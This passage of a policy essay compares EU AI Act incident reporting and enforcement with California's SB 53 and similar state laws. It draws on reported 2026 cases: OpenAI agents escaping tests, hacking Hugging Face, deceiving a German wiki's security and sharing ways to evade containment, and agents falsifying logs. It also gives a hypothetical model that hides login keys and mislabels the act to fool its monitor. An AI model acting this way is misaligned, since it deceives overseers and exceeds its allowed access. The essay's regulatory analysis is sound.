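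There is still a reason to keep the reporting threshold high. Developers design many tests to provoke bad behaviour, and a single evaluation can include hundreds of runs. If they had to report every lie a model told in a test, the AI Office would receive far more reports than it could read. A narrower duty could cover cases where a model escapes a closed environment, gains unauthorised access, or misleads staff outside a test designed to provoke deception.

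### The Code's deadlines

The Act sets no number of days for a report. The Code of Practice does, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out:

| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
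| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. The first report must include the dates, the harm, the chain of events and what the provider intends to do. If the provider doesn't know something yet, it must say so. The provider then sends an update every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep the records for at least five years.

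The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. GDPR data breach notification works similarly, as act legal notes. Companies that expect a fine for every report have a reason to describe incidents as less serious than they are.

The Code covers near misses only as background to a serious incident. After the incident, the provider must describe any connected patterns it noticed earlier, including near misses. The AI Office may therefore not learn about a warning sign until the harm has already happened.

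The line on cybersecurity breaches matters most for the events of 2026, because Article 3(49) does not mention such breaches. A breach can fall under the Code's five-day deadline even if it does not clearly fit any of the Act's four kinds of harm.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

OpenAI did report the July break-in to the AI Office. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue that it had to, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, doubt that the definition of a serious incident covers even the July break-in. They point out that the attack killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. They add that the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidance, but that the guidance is not binding.

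If the Act covers at least one of the models involved, the case for reporting is strong under the Code, which OpenAI had signed, because agents that break into another company's servers and take its passwords and code have carried out a cyberattack. Under the Act alone, the case is less clear. Stolen code and compromised servers could count as serious harm to property, though a court might want evidence of a large loss. The attack began in a test, but that is not a major obstacle, because the Act's preamble refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use".

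Similar events might go unreported if they are stopped before they cause harm. The agents reached the public internet on 8 July. If OpenAI had noticed and shut them down that evening, Hugging Face would have suffered no harm. OpenAI's containment would still have failed, but the AI Office might never have heard about it.

The Code might have required an even earlier report. OpenAI discovered the takeover of its internal service on 5 July. If that counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the five-day deadline would have fallen on 10 July, the day before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. But OpenAI could have argued that a problem inside its own network was not serious, and a first report might have contained little information. The AI Office also could not yet enforce the duty to report.

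### The German wiki

In the harder case, which began in May, OpenAI's agents had permission to read DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers, but not to change it. Thousands of them got around the restriction and left about 18,000 messages, according to *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle. They exchanged answers to test questions and tips for getting past the barriers meant to contain them. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) adds that they deceived the site's security systems to do so.

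Outside researchers published these findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day, called it a case of misalignment and promised a framework for disclosing such events. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Reuters had already established that the company's leaders knew about the incident weeks before they said anything.

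It is hard to call this a serious incident. The agents stole nothing, and the wiki was dormant, so few people can have wanted to use it while it was full of the agents' messages. Someone may have had to clean up the site, but that is hardly serious harm to property. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code sets deadlines, but none for this kind of event.

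The incident did very little harm, but it was a useful warning. It showed that OpenAI's agents could work together through an unintended channel, and that they used it to discuss how to evade containment. A prompt report about the wiki, with an analysis of the cause, might have led OpenAI's incident responders to look for such communication in July, when they missed it.

When asked about the wiki on 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied, "We have indeed received an incident report." AFP, Belga and Reuters all understood him to mean a report on that incident, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI did not report it. Regnier's answer makes a report more likely than not, but the three agencies' stories are not independent confirmations because they all relied on him.

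If OpenAI filed a report, nobody has said which duty it was filed under, and Regnier would not say when it arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Regnier told companies that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures the companies plan to take.

### Events that companies did not report

Euractiv also described an incident at RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account. The Commission knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggested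 that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading may well be correct, given how the Act defines the term.

On 16 September OpenAI announced its new framework for faster reporting and disclosed more cases of misalignment. This is an improvement, but a company can change a voluntary framework at any time. Voluntary disclosure had also been slow. Fischer and Presta write that after an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month before emailing the government's general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for how it had handled the case. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

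A duty to report also achieves little if the company hasn't noticed the incident. The Next Web observes that neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office detected the incident in the wiki case. The rule even gives careless companies an advantage, since companies that watch their agents closely will find more to report. The duty to "keep track" of incidents should prevent this, but the AI Office would have to prove that a company's monitoring was inadequate.

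Members of the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, told the Commission in October that many incidents may be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The members also warned that leading companies were building more powerful models with inadequate security.

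According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models. The Paris company that sells the office agent could use that channel if the underlying model began to hide errors from the company's customers. Only the whistleblower tool is likely to help when a developer keeps a model in-house.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, proposes also requiring companies to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious events, and companies would have to preserve the data the investigators need. At present the EU does not make developers share what they learned with the rest of the industry, and it does not require an outside investigation. METR, for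 example, could study the July attack only because OpenAI let it.

Kara also suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection to encourage early and candid reporting. But too much protection would let a company escape the consequences of negligence by reporting it. To avoid this, the protection could cover the act of reporting but not the failures reported.

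### What the AI Office can do

The Commission, which acts through the AI Office, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. These powers apply regardless of where a provider has its headquarters.

| Power | What it involves | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents and answers from a provider | First requests sent on 24 August |
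| Evaluate a model | Test it, if necessary with outside experts and access to its source code | None |
| Require corrective measures | Order a provider to comply or to reduce a systemic risk | None |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Limit or end its availability in the EU | None |
| Fine a provider | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The AI Office can normally evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can order measures against such a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

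The percentage exceeds the fixed sum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. One with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. Stan points out that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine, even if the company has broken no other rule. Incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine. This may be the AI Office's most useful power, because the Office could punish a company for hiding an incident without first proving that the incident was serious.

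Withdrawal works quickly if a model runs on its provider's servers, because the provider can end access for European customers within hours. It has much less effect on a model that people have already downloaded. It would have had no effect on the research model that led the July attack, because that model had no customers.

### From August to December

The first requests for information went to providers of general-purpose models three weeks after the powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the providers, found them more complicated than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 29 August.

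The Commission spoke more sharply after the wiki story. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

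Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, gave more detail about the requests in October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the AI Office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of, the safeguard that had failed at OpenAI in July.

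On 14 October Euronews revealed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI about Hugging Face and to Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. So far the AI Office has asked questions and published no finding that either company broke the law, although news outlets describe this as an investigation.

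Some lawyers doubt that it can go further. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

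The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but laboratories have to follow safety rules before a virus escapes. If the AI Office can act only after an escape has affected the EU, it must wait for the damage, which is also the problem with the definition of a serious incident. This reply is also narrower than the Code, which asks signatories to manage systemic risks during development.

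In November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Rapporteur story summarised by Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU had been affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The question about the EU may help the Commission answer lawyers such as Scannell. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It can ask about this even if no harm has occurred, so a request for information can uncover evidence of deception that the duty to report doesn't cover, provided the AI Office knows what to ask.

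### The lesson from the GDPR

If the AI Act had copied the GDPR's supervision system, OpenAI's main supervisor would probably have been in Ireland. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the data-protection authority in the country where it has its main European establishment. For many large American technology companies, that country is Ireland. Other national authorities can object to the Irish authority's draft decisions, and unresolved disputes go to the European Data Protection Board.

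This can take years. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the privacy group noyb filed complaints against companies including Google, Facebook and Instagram about how they obtained users' consent. Google's European headquarters did not yet count as its main establishment, so the French authority could decide alone, and it fined Google €50 million in less than eight months. The complaints against Facebook and Instagram went to the Irish authority, and other authorities disputed its draft decisions. It fined their owner, Meta, a total of €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints.

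The cases were not identical, but the difference in time is large enough to matter. In 2025 the EU adopted a separate law with deadlines for cross-border GDPR cases. Legislators negotiating the AI Act had good reason to avoid the same arrangement for a small number of companies whose models are available in every member state. Under national supervision, France would also have had to supervise Mistral while its government was defending the company's interests in Brussels.

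Central supervision can be slow. The Commission supervises the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act, and it took almost two years to fine the social network X after opening a case in December 2023. The GDPR also let a single national authority act early, as Italy's Garante did against ChatGPT. National authorities cannot do this under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because only the Commission can enforce them.

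The AI Office also lacks the independence of a data-protection authority. The EU Charter requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates with the US government and promotes European AI companies. The Office could therefore be reluctant to restrict European models, or American ones during a trade dispute, though there is no public evidence that either has happened. Borrowing more from data-protection law on this point might have strengthened the supervision of advanced AI.

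### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The AI Office's safety unit reportedly has 36 to 40 people. The Office as a whole had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on other things, such as encouraging companies to use AI.

Even a limited outside review of the July attack took three researchers six days. The safety unit has to follow several such incidents at once, while also reading the providers' frameworks and model reports, answering questions about the rules and keeping up with new models. A few dozen people could probably supervise the handful of leading companies if the companies cooperated and wrote good reports. The same staff would struggle to check those reports independently, especially if the number of models above the threshold keeps growing.

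The unit does have expert help. The Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate models, the Scientific Panel can alert it to risks, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But experts who understand the most advanced models often work, or recently worked, for the companies that make them, so the Office needs enough of its own staff to judge their advice.

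*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) records that by early October the Commission's own political allies were criticising the pace and resources of enforcement. The November open letter to EU leaders asked the Commission to follow up its requests with every step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, discusses the case for new liability rules, which would let victims pursue companies without waiting for the AI Office.

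The Commission says enforcement has begun. "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore," Regnier said in September. Four months of questions is not slow by the standards of the GDPR or the Digital Services Act, and if the AI Office made a hasty decision that the Court of Justice later annulled, its position would be weaker in every later case. But OpenAI has released Astra since the July attack, so by the time the AI Office reaches a conclusion about the models involved, the company may have replaced them.

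## Do laws written for catastrophic risk cover more?

California already had a law on advanced AI when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) deals only with catastrophic risk and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. None of the three is a data-protection or product-safety law, so comparing them with the EU AI Act can help test whether the Act's gaps come from its basis in those two kinds of law.

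The three texts have a lot in common. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the state's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with a version that repeats much of SB 53 word for word. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, as the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July, has the same core definitions. The main differences are in timing and supervision:

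| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Company must register before developing a model in the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million, in the bill as the Senate passed it |

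### What triggers the duties

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company can therefore have duties before it has a product, whereas the AI Act's duties for models generally depend on placing one on the market. But California's threshold is ten times the EU's, and Llama 3.1 falls between the two.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its most demanding duties only to "large" developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The revenue test means these duties still depend partly on market activity. A start-up that raises billions from investors but doesn't release its models has little revenue, so it needs no framework, however powerful its models are. It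 would still have to report incidents, but the bill sets fines only for large developers.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Loss of control is therefore part of a binding definition in California, while in the EU it appears in a recital and a voluntary code. OpenAI's framework for the EU Code uses the same figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. The framework came out eight months after SB 53 became law, so OpenAI probably took the figures from California.

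### Use inside the company

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must also explain how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks. In New York and Illinois, a developer can use a different schedule only if the state agrees.

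Lawyers are still arguing about whether the AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company. In California the argument is over smaller questions, such as when internal use becomes extensive. OpenAI could argue that its July research model, which only a few staff used, had not reached that point, but the duty to send summaries applies even when internal use is not extensive.

The state may not learn much from the summaries, because the company writes them and the law sets no minimum content. The public can't see them, since SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. One duty, publishing a transparency report on a model, still depends on release. It applies only when the developer makes the model available to others for something other than development or evaluation.

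### Deception before harm

All three laws define a "critical safety incident" that developers must report. Three of the four categories apply only if someone has been harmed. The fourth covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine that company's controls or monitoring.

This category covers deception only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Developers therefore don't have to report deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it. The AI Act has no equivalent category, because its definition of a serious incident requires actual harm.

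Suppose a large developer in San Francisco has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only to maintain the company's own computers. The model copies some login keys to a hidden file but records the copying in its log as a routine backup, so the program that monitors the log raises no alarm. An engineer finds the file on Monday, 1 March 2027. Nobody has used the keys or suffered any harm.

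The model is large enough to fall under SB 53, and it deceived the developer's monitoring during ordinary work. It is harder to show that the deception increased catastrophic risk, which the law also requires. The company could argue that keys to a few maintenance machines could never have led to 50 deaths. An official could reply that a model with hidden keys might start copies of itself that nobody monitors, and that evading control is one of the law's three routes to catastrophe. The official's argument seems stronger, but it would be much weaker if the model had only hidden that it skipped some tedious checks.

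If the incident qualifies, the company must report it to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. In the report, the company must explain why the incident qualifies and state whether it involved internal use. If the company had also run the model partly in New York, it would have to notify that state within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that the incident qualified.

But the company decides first whether the condition applies, and it has reasons to decide it doesn't. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees who work on such risks. If the engineer has one of those jobs and reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law, she can report it to California's Attorney General, and the company may not punish her for doing so.

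Under the AI Act, the same company might have no duty to report the episode, even if the Act covers the model, because the model did no harm. If the company had signed the Code of Practice, the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches might apply, but the company could argue that unused keys on its own network were not a serious breach. It would still have to consider the episode when it assessed the model's risks. The AI Office might learn of the episode only from a later report on another model, or if it happened to ask about such incidents.

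Once both authorities knew, the EU's AI Office would have more power to act, provided the Act covers the model. It could demand the logs, test the model and, if the evidence was serious enough, order the company to reduce the risk. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services review the report and pass it to other parts of government, but it doesn't let the office order any changes.

### Was the July break-in covered?

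OpenAI's hack showed how narrow California's definition is. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to it. The hack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't fit the three categories in the definition that require harm.

The deception category is more arguable. METR found that some of the agents had falsified records of their own actions, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. But the falsification was always small in scale, and OpenAI could deny that it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' break-in was more alarming, but no category covers a break-in that does limited damage. The EU's Code is broader here because it makes serious cyberattacks reportable in their own right.

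Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that settling for a narrower law had been a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI had also opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards".

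Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). His order can't change the definition of a critical safety incident, because it is in the statute.

### What the regulators can do

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, collects incident reports and, from 2027, publishes an anonymised summary each year. Fines require a lawsuit, which only the Attorney General can bring. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual revenue.

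None of the three laws lets a regulator test a model, restrict it or take it off the market. They mainly work by making companies keep their own promises. A large developer breaks the law if it ignores its published framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. This could deter a company that cares about its reputation, but a vague framework is easy to follow.

New York and Illinois go somewhat further. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and whom to contact, and contains nothing about whether the model is safe. The version of the Illinois bill that passed the Senate set the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day.

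Illinois's audits are a more substantial addition. Each year, an independent auditor with no financial interest in the developer must check whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report with appropriate redactions. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as checking companies against "their own standards". An auditor could confirm that a company had faithfully applied its test for deception even if the test doesn't work. Even so, the AI Act has no fixed requirement for an independent yearly audit of model providers.

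### What the three laws leave out

The Dublin company would have no duties under SB 53 for its recruitment software. Even if the software ran on a frontier model, the law would not cover discrimination against job applicants, because it does not count as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also has no rules on police facial recognition, credit scoring or software that infers employees' emotions. The New York and Illinois laws have the same limits.

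A law like SB 53 would not have covered the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority's software was far below any computing threshold, and it harmed families through thousands of separate decisions rather than in a single incident.

Some American states cover these harms in separate laws, while the EU put many of them in the AI Act alongside the GDPR. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and people can sue for violations. California's privacy regulator has written rules for automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing, which companies must follow from January 2027. SB 53 is therefore best compared with the Act's rules on systemic risk, and its narrow scope doesn't mean that California considers discrimination unimportant.

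### Other explanations for the differences

The AI Act and SB 53 differ in more than their legal starting points, and their dates may matter most. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and EU negotiators had largely settled its text by the end of 2023. SB 53 became law in September 2025. By then lawmakers had seen an open letter from AI company employees warning of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes. In December 2024, researchers also reported that in tests, OpenAI's o1 model sometimes tried to disable its monitoring and then denied doing so.

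Californian lawmakers could also draw on an existing practice. SB 53's preamble notes that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law made such frameworks compulsory. No AI company had one in April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

The EU's later work supports this explanation. The Code of Practice came out two months before SB 53 and deals with deception and loss of control in more detail, although its drafters had to work within the AI Act. European drafters with the same evidence therefore reached similar conclusions about which risks mattered. The date is a weaker explanation for the Act's reliance on placing models on the market and its narrow definition of a serious incident. Negotiators kept both in late 2023, when they knew enough about loss of control to mention it in Recital 110. Product-safety law better explains the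 reliance on market placement, but it doesn't explain the narrow definition, since EU rules on medical devices already covered near misses.

Lobbying explains how strong the laws are better than it explains which risks they cover. Companies pressed for lighter rules on both sides of the Atlantic. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection), but the final law does not. New York also dropped audits and whistleblower protections, and reduced its fines (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). Illinois then adopted audits, so industry pressure did not keep them out of every state's law.

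Campaigners also influenced what the laws cover. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the sponsors of SB 53 included Encode and the Secure AI Project. Both groups work on the dangers of advanced AI. In Brussels, consumer and digital-rights organisations played a much larger part in the debate from the start.

The US Constitution lets states legislate for public safety in general, so California, unlike the EU, didn't need to present its law as a way of helping trade. But they have to be careful about regulating business in other states. New York limited its law to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, which MultiState thinks may help the law survive legal challenges.

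Congress can also override state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A draft bill from two members of Congress would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). President Trump had already issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation. A state that tried to withdraw a model from sale would therefore risk a conflict with the federal government, which may help explain why none of the three laws allows it.

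Geography probably affects how the laws treat internal use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so the state can regulate what they do in their own offices. The EU mostly encounters these companies through the products they sell to Europeans, so a sale is the obvious point for its duties to begin. But geography doesn't explain why the EU left the position of its own developers, such as Mistral, so unclear.

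California's lawmakers covered loss of control despite their background in privacy. The state has one of America's strictest privacy laws, and the Assembly committee responsible for privacy and consumer protection examined both SB 1047 and SB 53.
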